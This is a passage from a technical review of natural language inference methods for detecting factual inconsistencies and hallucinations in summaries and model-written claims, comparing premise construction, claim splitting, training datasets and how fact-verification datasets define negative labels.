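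XSum's one-sentence summaries condense a whole article, so this problem should be especially visible there. Glover and colleagues found that the MNLI and VitaminC model scored 69.8% on XSum when given whole articles and 65.6% when given single source sentences. On the FactCC sentences, which stay closer to the wording of the source, the model scored higher with single sentences (89.9%) than with whole articles (84.6%).

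Pronouns can lower the entailment score even when one source sentence contains all the relevant facts. In an example from *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), the source calls the footballer Chris Gunter "he" and the claim uses his name. Replacing the pronoun with the name raised the score from 0.09 to 0.83. Across the paper's test data, replacing pronouns in both the source and the claims raised average balanced accuracy from 64.8% to 69.2%. Naming the person in the claim is of limited use if the source sentence still says "he". Changing only the claims raised accuracy to 66.4%, and *MiniCheck* (2024), which tested detectors on ten datasets, rewrote only the claims and found no benefit.

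Combining sentence scores carelessly can also cause the opposite error, where the system fails to recognise neutral claims. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a scientific fact-checker that scores retrieved sentences separately and then compares only their entailment and contradiction probabilities. It correctly identified only 5% of the 1,025 claims labelled "not enough evidence". For most of the claims it missed, over 90% of the probability was on neutral, but the verdict depended only on the small remainder.

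### Widening the premise

One remedy is to join the relevant source sentences into a single premise. Schuster and colleagues first score every source sentence, then combine the most entailing and most contradicting ones into a new premise and run the model again. According to figures collected by Glover and colleagues, the average score on the SummaC benchmark stayed at 73.3% with this method. The score rose 3.4 points on the XSum summaries and fell 3.4 points on the FactCC sentences.

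A fixed number of sentences will be too many for some claims and too few for others. InFusE, the method introduced in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, adds source sentences one at a time, starting with the best match, and stops when the neutral probability no longer falls. A falling neutral probability is taken as a sign that the evidence is beginning to support or contradict the claim. Over seven summarisation tasks, InFusE averaged an AUC of 65.8%, against 63.8% for the basic SummaC method and 58.7% for whole documents. The improvement is modest, and on chemistry papers, meeting transcripts and groups of news articles InFusE scored between 52% and 54%, barely better than guessing.

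FIZZ, the detector built by Yang and colleagues, adds neighbouring sentences to the premise only when the best source sentence does not entail the claim, for a premise of up to three sentences. This raised balanced accuracy from 66.3% to 69.3% on XSum summaries but only from 72.2% to 72.6% on CNN/DailyMail. However, a premise made of neighbouring sentences can't combine facts from distant parts of a document. The procedure in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) has the same limit, since it retrieves several passages but scores each one separately and keeps the highest score.

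### Breaking summary sentences into smaller claims

Summary sentences can also be too large. The InFusE paper gives the example of a summary sentence stating that Lufthansa has launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The source supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights. No source sentence scored above 0.61 for the whole summary sentence, on a scale adjusted for readability. Splitting the sentence in two gave best scores of 7.81 for the legal challenge and 1.74 for the cancellations, which shows that the error is in the second part.

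Many detectors have a language model break each sentence further into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single claim. FIZZ does this and uses the lowest fact score as the summary's score. Its average balanced accuracy was 71.0% with atomic facts and 64.7% without them. The choice of language model mattered almost as much, with accuracy ranging from 65.2% to 71.0% across five models given the same prompt. Models that wrote shorter facts tended to do better.

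The language model can also introduce errors. One turned a sentence about a mass rising above sea level into the "fact" that "the mass is a noun", so Yang and colleagues discard facts that the summary doesn't entail. That filter can't catch every problem. In another case, the detector accepted a full sentence but gave the extracted fact "The tweet was about a rocket landing" a score of only 0.33. The summary was consistent but failed because the lowest score determines the result. More recent splitting seems fairly reliable. *VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions, which found that 11 were split badly, usually with minor consequences.

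Other studies found much smaller benefits from splitting sentences, or none. Glover and colleagues saw balanced accuracy fall from 75.1% to 71.4% when they divided summary sentences into smaller units. In InFusE, splitting added 0.2 points of AUC on average, with a gain of about five points on chemistry papers and a loss of about three on CNN/DailyMail. *MiniCheck* tested eight detectors with and without splitting claims into atomic facts, and the changes ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3, with GPT-4 gaining 0.3. Since most claims contained two to four facts, checking them separately took two to four times as much computation.

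The quality of the evidence may explain part of this disagreement. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points on one dataset when each part had its own matching evidence. When every part received the same evidence as the original claim, the gain disappeared, and accuracy on another dataset fell by 5.2 points. Splitting remains common. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026) both describe detectors that check extracted claims one by one.

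A detector with three labels also needs a rule for combining the labels of individual facts into one. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) labels a hypothesis entailed if all its facts are entailed, contradicted if at least one is contradicted, and neutral otherwise. On SNLI, four NLI models were 0.6 to 0.8 points less accurate with this rule than when they judged each hypothesis whole. The loss looks small partly because 89% of the hypotheses contained only one fact. If the loss fell entirely on the other 11%, accuracy on those would drop by roughly seven points for the best model. Training on single facts raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on hypotheses with three facts, though the test set had only 149 of these.

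Even correct labels for the parts would not always give the right label for the whole. Suppose a source states that a company hired only one of two candidates, Anna and Ben, without identifying which, and a summary claims that it hired both. "The company hired Anna" and "The company hired Ben" are each neutral, so the rule labels the whole claim neutral, although the source contradicts it.

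## Choosing the training data

The best NLI model in the SummaC experiments was trained on VitaminC as well as MNLI, but it also had a different architecture from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Most comparisons of training data have the same problem, because researchers who introduce a dataset usually choose their own base model, test sets and metric. The most useful evidence comes from a few studies that trained the same base model on several datasets.

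In those studies, models have usually done best when trained on data that resembles the texts being checked. However, models trained on artificial errors can fail badly on unfamiliar documents, and mixing in ordinary NLI data often limits the failure.

### Harder NLI data

ANLI's premises are paragraphs, mostly from Wikipedia with a little news, and its annotators tried over several rounds to write hypotheses that fooled a model. According to *TRUE*, VitaminC's annotators saw a Wikipedia sentence before and after a factual edit. They wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse holds. If the edit contradicted nothing, they wrote neutral claims.

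Suppose an edit to a sentence changes a film's reported takings from $40 million to $60 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that the film took more than $50 million, and the new one supports it. The claim shares the same words with both sentences, so a model that relies on lexical overlap will get one wrong.

The main evidence for ANLI comes from *TRUE*. Honovich and colleagues collected 11 datasets, reduced their labels to "consistent" and "inconsistent", and compared 12 metrics on them. One metric was the entailment probability from T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on ANLI. The model took the whole source and the whole generated text as a single input.

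Earlier studies had mostly checked whether a metric ranked entire summarisation systems as people did, which is little evidence of whether it can judge a single text. Honovich and colleagues used AUC, which tests how well a metric judges individual texts and let them compare the metrics without tuning a cut-off for each.

SummaC and Q² came closest to the ANLI model's performance. Q² generates questions from the text being checked, answers them from the source, and uses an NLI model to compare the two sets of answers. Its components were also T5-11B models. The table gives AUC for each metric and for the average of their three scores.

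| Dataset | Texts judged | Examples | Consistent | T5-11B, ANLI | SummaC | Q² | Three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | News summaries | 671 | 33.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 91.2% |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 1,600 | 81.6% | 80.5% | 81.7% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| MNBM | XSum summaries | 2,500 | 10.2% | 77.9% | 71.3% | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| QAGS-C | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 235 | 48.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 83.5% | 87.7% |
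| QAGS-X | XSum summaries | 239 | 48.5% | 83.8% | 78.1% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | 836 | 33.7% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.7% | 86.2% |
| Q² data | Dialogue replies | 1,088 | 57.7% | 72.7% | 77.4% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| DialFact | Dialogue replies | 8,689 | 38.5% | 77.7% | 84.1% | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| PAWS | Reworded sentences | 8,000 | 44.2% | 86.4% | 88.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| FEVER | Claims about Wikipedia | 18,209 | 35.1% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 94.7% |
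| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia | 63,054 | 49.9% | 88.3% | 97.9% | 81.4% | 96.1% |
| Average without FEVER and VitaminC | | | | 81.5% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

The averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model had been trained on VitaminC, which includes revised FEVER examples. QuestEval, the other question-based metric, averaged only 71.4%.

The ANLI model and Q² nearly tie overall, but their scores differ widely by task. On the five summary datasets, the ANLI model averages 82.7% and Q² 77.9%. On the three dialogue datasets, Q² leads by 82.2% to 77.7%. Personal remarks may explain part of the gap on dialogue. SummaC and the ANLI model both rejected an otherwise accurate reply about therapy, probably because it ended with the speaker's plan to try therapy.

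ANLI worked well partly because the model trained on it was so large. A smaller T5 trained on the same data averaged 76.8%. SummaC came within 0.1 points of T5-11B with a far smaller NLI model, but it had to split the texts, which T5-11B did not need to do. All three metrics got worse on sources longer than about 200 tokens, though T5-11B's AUC stayed above 82.5% even on sources of more than 500.

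Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the datasets. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples that all three metrics got wrong and found that 35 were mislabeled, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

### Long premises from reading tests

Reading-comprehension datasets have long passages and far more examples than datasets of annotated summaries. Mishra, Patel and colleagues converted four of them into NLI data in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020). The passage becomes the premise, and a question combined with one of its answer options becomes the hypothesis. The hypothesis is labelled entailed if the answer is right and not entailed if it is wrong.

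Both methods of converting a question and its answer into a statement made errors. For a question about which building four captives were inside on Tuesday, the answer was CNN headquarters, but grammar rules produced "The four captives inside on Tuesday were CNN headquarters." A language model wrote more natural sentences but sometimes dropped or invented facts. Mishra and colleagues therefore kept the model's sentence only if its length was within 20% of the combined length of the question and answer. Otherwise they used the rules or joined the question to the answer.

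They trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on the 503 FactCC sentences and on Falke's two ranking tasks. The FactCC column gives balanced accuracy.

| Training data | Average premise | FactCC sentences | Correct summary ranked first | Sentence pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, whole articles | 22 words | 51.9% | 49.5% | 81.8% |
| MNLI, articles split | 22 words | 69.9% | 66.4% | 81.2% |
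| CosmosQA | 75 words | 56.0% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| DREAM | 110 words | 75.7% | 68.2% | 78.3% |
| MultiRC | 252 words | 82.0% | 67.2% | 72.2% |
| RACE | 271 words | 86.6% | 75.7% | 86.6% |

Mishra and colleagues credit the longer premises, which fits the FactCC column but not the last one. Each premise in the last column is a single sentence, yet RACE still beat MNLI by almost five points, and MultiRC did worst even though its training premises are nearly as long as RACE's. RACE also has about 88,000 questions, compared with 27,000 in MultiRC and 6,000 in DREAM, and the RACE model learned by choosing among several answers to the same question, which is good practice for ranking summaries.

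The comparison models in the FactCC study were trained without neutral examples. Mishra and colleagues instead merged neutral with contradiction and chose the cut-off on validation data. Their MNLI model still scored 51.9% on the same sentences, against 51.5% for the FactCC study's MNLI model, so the missing neutral examples were probably not the main reason that MNLI models failed on whole articles.

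### Errors planted in human summaries

Utama and colleagues built the Falsesum dataset from human-written summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. A program blanks out parts of a summary, and a T5 model fills the gaps. In one mode, the model learns to pick the right phrases from a list. The program then removes those phrases from the list, so the model has to insert wrong ones from the article. In the other mode, the model learns to invent the missing phrases.

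In one original summary, two Pennsylvania judges had pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges. In the false version, many of the children in the story face the charges. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the summaries meant to be false and found that 86% of those made with phrases from the article, and 81% of those made with invented phrases, were inconsistent with the article.

The Falsesum paper compares its data with other datasets by training RoBERTa-base on MNLI, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged, plus 100,000 examples from one dataset at a time. The table gives balanced accuracy, except in the Falke column, which gives the share of documents for which the model ranked a correct summary first.

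| Added to MNLI | FactCC | Falke | QAGS | SummEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.9% | 51.4% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Nothing, articles split | 72.1% | 68.0% | 71.1% | 55.3% | 66.6% |
| ANLI | 53.9% | 55.8% | 53.5% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| DocNLI | 58.1% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| FactCC | 73.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% | 60.0% | 68.7% |
| Falsesum | 83.5% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% | 74.2% |

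(The paper prints averages of 51.43% for the first row and 69.02% for FactCC, which do not match its individual scores.)

ANLI and DocNLI, a collection of long-premise examples converted from other tasks, barely helped. Utama and colleagues concluded that length may not be the main problem. RACE's results suggest that long premises can help but evidently aren't enough.

The quality of the false examples seems to matter too. Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict the labels in each dataset without seeing the articles. It was right 82% of the time on FactCC data, 78% on DocNLI and 69% on Falsesum, where guessing would give 50% to 54%. A model trained on FactCC data can therefore do well by spotting clumsy sentences, without comparing them with the source.

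Removing the errors made from article phrases lowered the average by 5.0 points, and removing the errors containing invented material lowered it by 2.2. The benchmarks consist mostly of CNN/DailyMail summaries, which seldom contain invented material, so the second drop might be larger on other datasets.

Utama and colleagues also tried keeping only the true or only the false summary of each article, so that the training data never included both. This lowered the score by 1.1 points. VitaminC relies on a similar contrast, but it changes the evidence and keeps the claim the same. If the result carries over, near-identical pairs help only a little.

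### Summaries that models wrote

Planted errors may not look like the ones that summarisation models make. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) collected real errors instead. They trained T5 models of five sizes on XSum and had them summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article, which produced 1.4 million labelled examples. It labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent but only 14% of the largest model's, so weak summarisers are an easy source of errors.

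On the summary datasets in *TRUE*, adding all of this data to ANLI raised T5-11B's AUC from 82.7% to 87.8%. This was higher than the 84.9% scored by FLAN-PaLM, the teacher model.

Gekhman and colleagues also ran the most informative comparison of training data. They took 100,000 examples from each dataset, half of them consistent and all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and trained T5-11B on them with and without ANLI. The comparison included FactEdit, which also has a model rewrite parts of human summaries. The table gives average AUC on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and on summaries of articles from XSum, a source the training data did not cover.

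| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | CNN/DailyMail, with ANLI | XSum, with ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | – | – | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| DocNLI | 81.7% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| FactCC | 81.2% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| FactEdit | 80.7% | 66.2% | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| Falsesum | 87.2% | 69.7% | 87.8% | 75.4% |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2% | 85.7% | 87.9% | 86.0% |

Falsesum did as well as TrueTeacher on CNN/DailyMail but far worse on XSum. Its earlier success came on benchmarks that mostly used the same news collection as its training data. Adding ANLI improved every dataset's XSum result, by as much as 16 points for FactCC. Even so, only TrueTeacher did better on XSum than ANLI alone, by one point.

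That lead may also be partly due to the design of the comparison. TrueTeacher's articles came from CNN/DailyMail, but the models that summarised them were trained on XSum, so their summaries probably resembled the XSum test summaries in style. None of the other datasets had this advantage. A fairer test would use summaries that resemble neither CNN/DailyMail nor XSum.

Adding ANLI helps a small model less reliably. When Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with the much smaller T5-base, adding ANLI to FactCC data lowered the XSum score from 68.5% to 67.2%. Combining ANLI with TrueTeacher data, however, brought T5-base to an average of 81.9%, almost equal to the 82.0% that T5-11B reached with ANLI alone.

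### Data written for checking claims

Current language models often write sentences that combine several facts, and each fact may depend on different parts of the source. *MiniCheck* introduced training data designed for such sentences. In one method, GPT-3.5 breaks a human-written claim into facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only together. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences and others that each leave one out. In the other method, GPT-4 summarises parts of a news article, a program deletes sentences from the article one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts still have support.

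Deleting a sentence from a document often leaves the claim supported. In the first method, 53% of the documents meant to lack support still supported the claim, and the researchers discarded them. They checked 80 of the finished examples by hand and agreed with about four in five of the labels.

The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, chosen because they had fooled a model. Using more of ANLI didn't help. They also merged the neutral and contradiction labels into a single "unsupported" label.

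They tested the models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims written mostly by language models. Flan-T5, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% when trained on the combined data and 61.4% when trained on all of ANLI. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million NLI examples, scored 61.0%. Scale had made NLI data work well on the older summaries in *TRUE*, but not on LLM-AggreFact.

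Without the 14,000 synthetic examples, Flan-T5's score fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. With a cut-off tuned for each dataset, the score fell only from 75.1% to 69.1%, so more than half of the original drop was due to a badly placed cut-off. The benchmark also suits this kind of training because it contains few contradictions. A detector mostly has to notice missing support, which it can learn from examples with deleted sentences.

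In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) found that MiniCheck's claims were still too simple. They represented each document as a graph, with people and things as nodes and the relations between them as links. Of the claims MiniCheck's method produced from news articles, 71% depended on a single link, compared with 43% to 51% of claims that language models had written in response to real tasks.

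Their own method picks a chain of links, has GPT-4o write a claim covering the whole chain, and removes one link from the document to make an unsupported example. They also converted question-answering datasets that require several steps of reasoning, much as Mishra and colleagues had done. In all, they added about 16,700 examples to MiniCheck's data and trained the same base models. The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, which by then had eleven datasets.

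| Base model | MiniCheck, tuned cut-offs | FactCG, tuned cut-offs | MiniCheck, fixed cut-off | FactCG, fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.4% | 75.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| DeBERTa | 74.1% | 77.2% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

FactCG replaced MiniCheck as the best detector of its size, but only the DeBERTa version improved without separate tuning for each dataset. Lei and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a point may not be meaningful.

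They also tested the models on claims that need several source sentences, first with the full document and then with one of those sentences deleted. A detector should accept the claim the first time and reject it the second. Both models had been trained on examples with deleted evidence. Of the claims each model initially accepted, MiniCheck's DeBERTa model rejected only 38% after the deletion, and FactCG rejected 45%.

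Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) improved on FactCG by changing the training procedure. In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, they translated training examples into French and back, then penalised the model when its prediction changed. Their DeBERTa model averaged an F1 of 79.7% on LLM-AggreFact, against 77.1% for FactCG's. These figures aren't comparable with balanced accuracy. The old FactCC model had an F1 of 77.3%, slightly above both MiniCheck models, so the choice of measure can change the ranking a great deal.

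### What removing NLI data costs

All the MiniCheck and FactCG models with scores on LLM-AggreFact had NLI data somewhere in their training. The DeBERTa and Flan-T5 versions train on the 21,000 ANLI examples. The RoBERTa versions start from AlignScore, an earlier detector trained on 4.7 million examples from NLI and other tasks recast as NLI. *MiniCheck* also describes Flan-T5 models trained without ANLI, each on 7,000 synthetic examples from one of two methods. Each was better than a model trained on all of ANLI at judging examples made by the other method. But the paper gives no LLM-AggreFact scores for these models, so it is unknown how much removing NLI data from the training mixes would reduce performance on real claims.

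The clearest figures for other datasets come from Gekhman and colleagues. Across all the summary tests, leaving out ANLI lowered T5-11B's score by 7.6 points when the other data was FactCC, 2.8 with Falsesum and 1.2 with TrueTeacher. With DocNLI, leaving out ANLI raised the score by 0.4 points. ANLI seems to add less when the other data is better, although DocNLI doesn't fit this pattern. TrueTeacher also benefits indirectly from NLI data, because FLAN-PaLM was trained on it before labelling the summaries.

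Two studies from 2025 tested training data with a fixed base model, but they leave the question open. *MedHal* describes a medical-text detector based on Llama-3-8B. Training it on summarisation data alone helped more than training it on question answering or information extraction data alone. The researchers left NLI out of this comparison because they had too few NLI examples.

*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) compares NLI datasets used for a different purpose, which is to choose which attention heads, small components inside a language model, to monitor for signs of hallucination. In one set of results, the choice of dataset made little difference on three of four test sets, where SNLI, ANLI and MNLI gave nearly equal AUCs. It made a large difference on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, where SNLI gave 86%, ANLI 85% and MNLI 41%, which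 is worse than guessing.

### Domain, length and budget

For summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, Falsesum with ANLI performs about as well as TrueTeacher and doesn't need a huge model to label the data. For other documents, TrueTeacher's method is safer because it needs no human-written summaries, so a team can apply it to its own documents. It also works in other languages. When Gekhman and colleagues added 100,000 examples in English, French, Spanish and German to a multilingual model's NLI data, the model's average AUC across 45 languages rose from 73.3% to 77.2%. For checking claims that language models make about a source, the FactCG mix has the best evidence of these datasets, particularly with DeBERTa.

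Long sources don't always require long training examples, because the source can be split. FactCG divides documents into chunks of 400 to 550 tokens and keeps the highest score, though this can miss a claim whose evidence is spread across chunks. A team that wants to avoid splitting could use RACE or a very large model trained on ANLI, since small models trained on ANLI have done poorly on whole articles.

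For a team with no budget for generating data, the simplest option is SummaC's approach, which applies an existing model trained on MNLI and VitaminC to sentence pairs. Once the newer data exists, training on it is fast. Lei and colleagues needed between 7 and 32 minutes on four GPUs. A small detector is also cheap to run. At 2024 prices, checking the 13,000 claims in LLM-AggreFact cost $0.24 with MiniCheck's Flan-T5 and $107 with GPT-4.

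Fewer datasets suit a detector that must report "no evidence" separately. ANLI and VitaminC distinguish neutral from contradiction. The converted reading tests, Falsesum, TrueTeacher, MiniCheck's synthetic data and FactCG's additions have only two labels, so a model trained on them alone can learn whether a claim is supported, but not whether the source contradicts an unsupported claim.

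## What the negative label means in each dataset

A model trained on several datasets learns whatever each one counts as a negative example. SNLI labels every negative as either neutral or contradiction. Other datasets have a single negative label, which may cover contradicted claims, unsupported claims, sentences that merely differ in meaning, or questions that ask for different things. Datasets that separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones use different criteria, so the same claim and evidence can be labeled refuted in one dataset and not enough information (NEI) in another.

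### The same-event assumption

In the earlier example of the two sinking boats, the label depended on whether both sentences described the same event. SNLI ties both sentences to one photograph, but MNLI has no photographs. Its premises come from ten kinds of speech and writing, including phone calls, travel guides and fiction. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore asked workers to write about "the situation or event in the line". For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was "definitely correct" about that situation, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect".

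Bowman and colleagues explain why the instructions have to tie both sentences to the same event. If annotators never assumed that two sentences described the same event, they would find contradictions only between broad statements, because almost any two particular events can both happen. If they always assumed it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today." Asking for two descriptions of one scene avoids both problems.

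Many SNLI labels depend on the assumption that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene. One premise reads "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people," and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, although a man could be driving down a lonely road while a race starts somewhere else.

Neutral hypotheses in both datasets tend to be plausible additions to the scene, because workers had to write something that might be true of it. In one MNLI example, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the neutral hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Neutral hypotheses are rarely unrelated to the premise.

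The assumption that both sentences describe the same event is less suitable when a detector such as SummaC splits the texts into sentences, because most of the source sentences it pairs with a summary sentence are about something else. A model trained on this assumption may label such a pair a contradiction when the correct label is neutral. That does little harm if the detector uses only the entailment probability, but it could cause errors if the detector looks for the strongest contradiction.

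### Refuted claims and missing evidence

Fact-verification datasets use the labels supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI), which seem to correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. How closely they correspond depends on how much evidence annotators needed to label a claim refuted.

In *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), one group of annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered them by rephrasing them, negating them, replacing part of them, or making them more general or more specific. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then searched Wikipedia and labelled each claim. The alteration did not determine the label. For instance, changing "Barack Obama toured the UK" to "Barack Obama visited France" produces a claim that the original sentence neither supports nor refutes, but that another page might support.

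FEVER's guidelines allowed annotators to refute a claim if the evidence stated the opposite, or if it gave a different answer where only one was possible, such as a place of birth. Jobs, film roles and nationalities did not count as exclusive, so an article that calls someone an actor does not refute the claim that the person is a lawyer. In the paper's best-known example, the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence is an article that calls her a Colombian singer. Under the guidelines this is NEI, because a person can hold two citizenships.

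A neutral label concerns a single premise, whereas FEVER's annotators chose NEI when they could find nothing in Wikipedia that supported or refuted the claim. They recorded no evidence for these claims, so anyone who trains a model on them must first choose a passage to serve as the premise.

Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) considered FEVER's verdict on the Shakira claim unnatural, and in *FEVEROUS* they labelled the claim refuted on the same evidence. Their dataset contains longer claims, checked against both the text and the tables of Wikipedia. Annotators asked themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" and labelled the claim refuted if the answer was yes.

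This rule counts a fact's absence from an article as evidence against it. That makes some sense for an encyclopedia, which would probably mention it if a famous singer had Canadian citizenship, but less for a news story, which leaves out most facts about the people in it. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that their rule leaves more room for ambiguity, since the verdict depends partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to contain. A model trained on both datasets can also receive opposite labels for the same kind of pair.

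The share of NEI claims fell from 26% in FEVER to 5% in FEVEROUS. The looser rule for refuting claims probably contributed, but so did the instructions for writing claims, which required annotators to make the first of every three either supported or refuted.

In *AVERITEC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) went further in allowing judgements of probability. They collected 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and had annotators break each fact-check into questions and answers. A different annotator then read only those questions and answers, chose a verdict and wrote a justification, which could draw on common sense as well as the evidence.

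AVeriTeC gives the example of a claim that a group's vaccination rate was 50% by 1 February, with evidence that it was 33% by 31 January. An annotator may refute the claim by arguing that such a rise in one day is unlikely. The earlier figure does not strictly rule out the later one, so the annotator is marking the claim as very improbable. NLI annotators similarly accept very probable inferences as entailment, but AVeriTeC's example relies on an explicit estimate of how much the rate could rise in a day.

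AVeriTeC also has a fourth label, for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. This label covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. A source can entail such a claim, so treating every label except "supported" as not entailed would train a consistency detector to reject some entailed claims. In the training set, 56.8% of claims are refuted, 27.6% are supported, 9.2% lack enough evidence and 6.4% have the fourth label.

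Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) found it too hard to separate refuted claims from NEI claims in *HoVer*, where a claim can require evidence from as many as four Wikipedia articles. For example, one claim is that "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director", and the evidence concerns a film by Christopher Nolan, an English director. "American" conflicts with "English", but Bale could have starred in another film that year with an American director, so the correct label under the guidelines was NEI. As with the sinking boats, the label depends on whether the claim and the evidence describe the same thing.

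Jiang and colleagues gave trained annotators a long list of rules and examples for such cases. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched. When refuted and NEI were counted as one label, 90% matched, so about 27 of the 37 disagreements were over which kind of negative a claim was. The published dataset merges the two, leaving only supported and not-supported. This made the labels more reliable but removed the distinction that a no-evidence detector needs.

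VitaminC avoids some of these difficulties because its annotators wrote each claim to fit a particular edit (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021, *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*). They used NEI only where an explicit contradiction was impossible. A refuted label can still depend on an assumption about time. One edit raised the reported sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that the Prius had sold more than 5 million units gives no date, so the old sentence refutes it only if both refer to the same time.

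Some edits in VitaminC only add or remove a fact, and for these the annotators wrote a single claim. The version without the fact would usually stay on the same subject but neither support nor refute the claim, which makes it a useful example for the no-evidence (NEI) class. VitaminC has 69,291 NEI pairs, about 14% of the total, all from real edits. Another 163,180 pairs are based on artificial edits to FEVER sentences, and all of these are either supported or refuted.

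SciFact, a dataset for checking scientific claims against research paper abstracts, also has three labels. Each label applies to a claim and a particular abstract, so its NEI is closer to neutral than FEVER's is. For example, if an abstract reports only that a drug lowered blood pressure in mice, the label for the claim that it does so in people would be NEI, even if another paper settled the claim.

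### How DocNLI made its negatives

Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) built *DocNLI* to provide NLI data with premises and hypotheses longer than a sentence. They converted ANLI, the question-answering dataset SQuAD and three collections of news summaries, and labelled each pair entailed or not entailed. They created the negatives using several procedures, which would produce different mixtures of neutral and contradictory pairs.

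| Source of the negative | Procedure | Likely relation to the premise |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Merge neutral and contradiction | Either |
| SQuAD | Turn a question and a wrong answer into a statement | Contradiction if only one answer is possible, otherwise often neutral |
| Summary, word replacement | Mask eight words and let BERT fill them in | Mixed |
| Summary, entity replacement | Replace five names, places, dates or similar items | Often contradiction |
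| Summary, sentence replacement | Have a language model write a new sentence | Often neutral |
| Altered summary as premise | Use the original summary as the hypothesis | Mixed |

For the SQuAD pairs, suppose a passage states that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work. A wrong answer to "When did the bridge open?" might produce the statement "The bridge opened in 1924", which the passage contradicts. A wrong answer to "Who campaigned for the bridge?" might name an engineer mentioned elsewhere in the passage, and the passage may well not state whether the engineer also campaigned for it.

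The paper shows all three kinds of altered summary for one article. The article reports that Britain's Serious Fraud Office has dropped an investigation into three businessmen in a case involving Unaoil, a Monaco-based consultancy. Entity replacement produced a summary in which Unaoil drops the investigation and the Serious Fraud Office is an oil consultancy. The article contradicts that description of the office.

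Word replacement changed "dropped" to "launched". Taken alone, the resulting claim is close to true, because the office must have opened the investigation before dropping it. Other replacements in the same summary produced nonsense such as "the Serious financial Office".

Sentence replacement added a spokesman who was "unable to confirm or deny" that an inquiry had taken place. In the article, a spokesman describes the wider Unaoil investigation as active. Some readers would call this a contradiction, while others would say the spokesman could have made both remarks. In general, invented sentences are more likely than swapped names to be neutral. The language model that wrote them saw the preceding part of the summary but not the article, so its sentences often don't conflict with any particular fact in the article.

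Yin and colleagues read 200 altered summaries and found that none was true given its document. They attribute this to the large number of changes in each summary. The result is good evidence that very few of these negatives are entailed, but Yin and colleagues did not record how many the document contradicted and how many it merely failed to support. A summary can also contain both kinds of error, which a single label for the whole text cannot show.

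The training set is nearly balanced, with 466,653 entailed pairs and 475,661 that are not entailed. Only about 12% of the pairs in the development and test sets are entailed.

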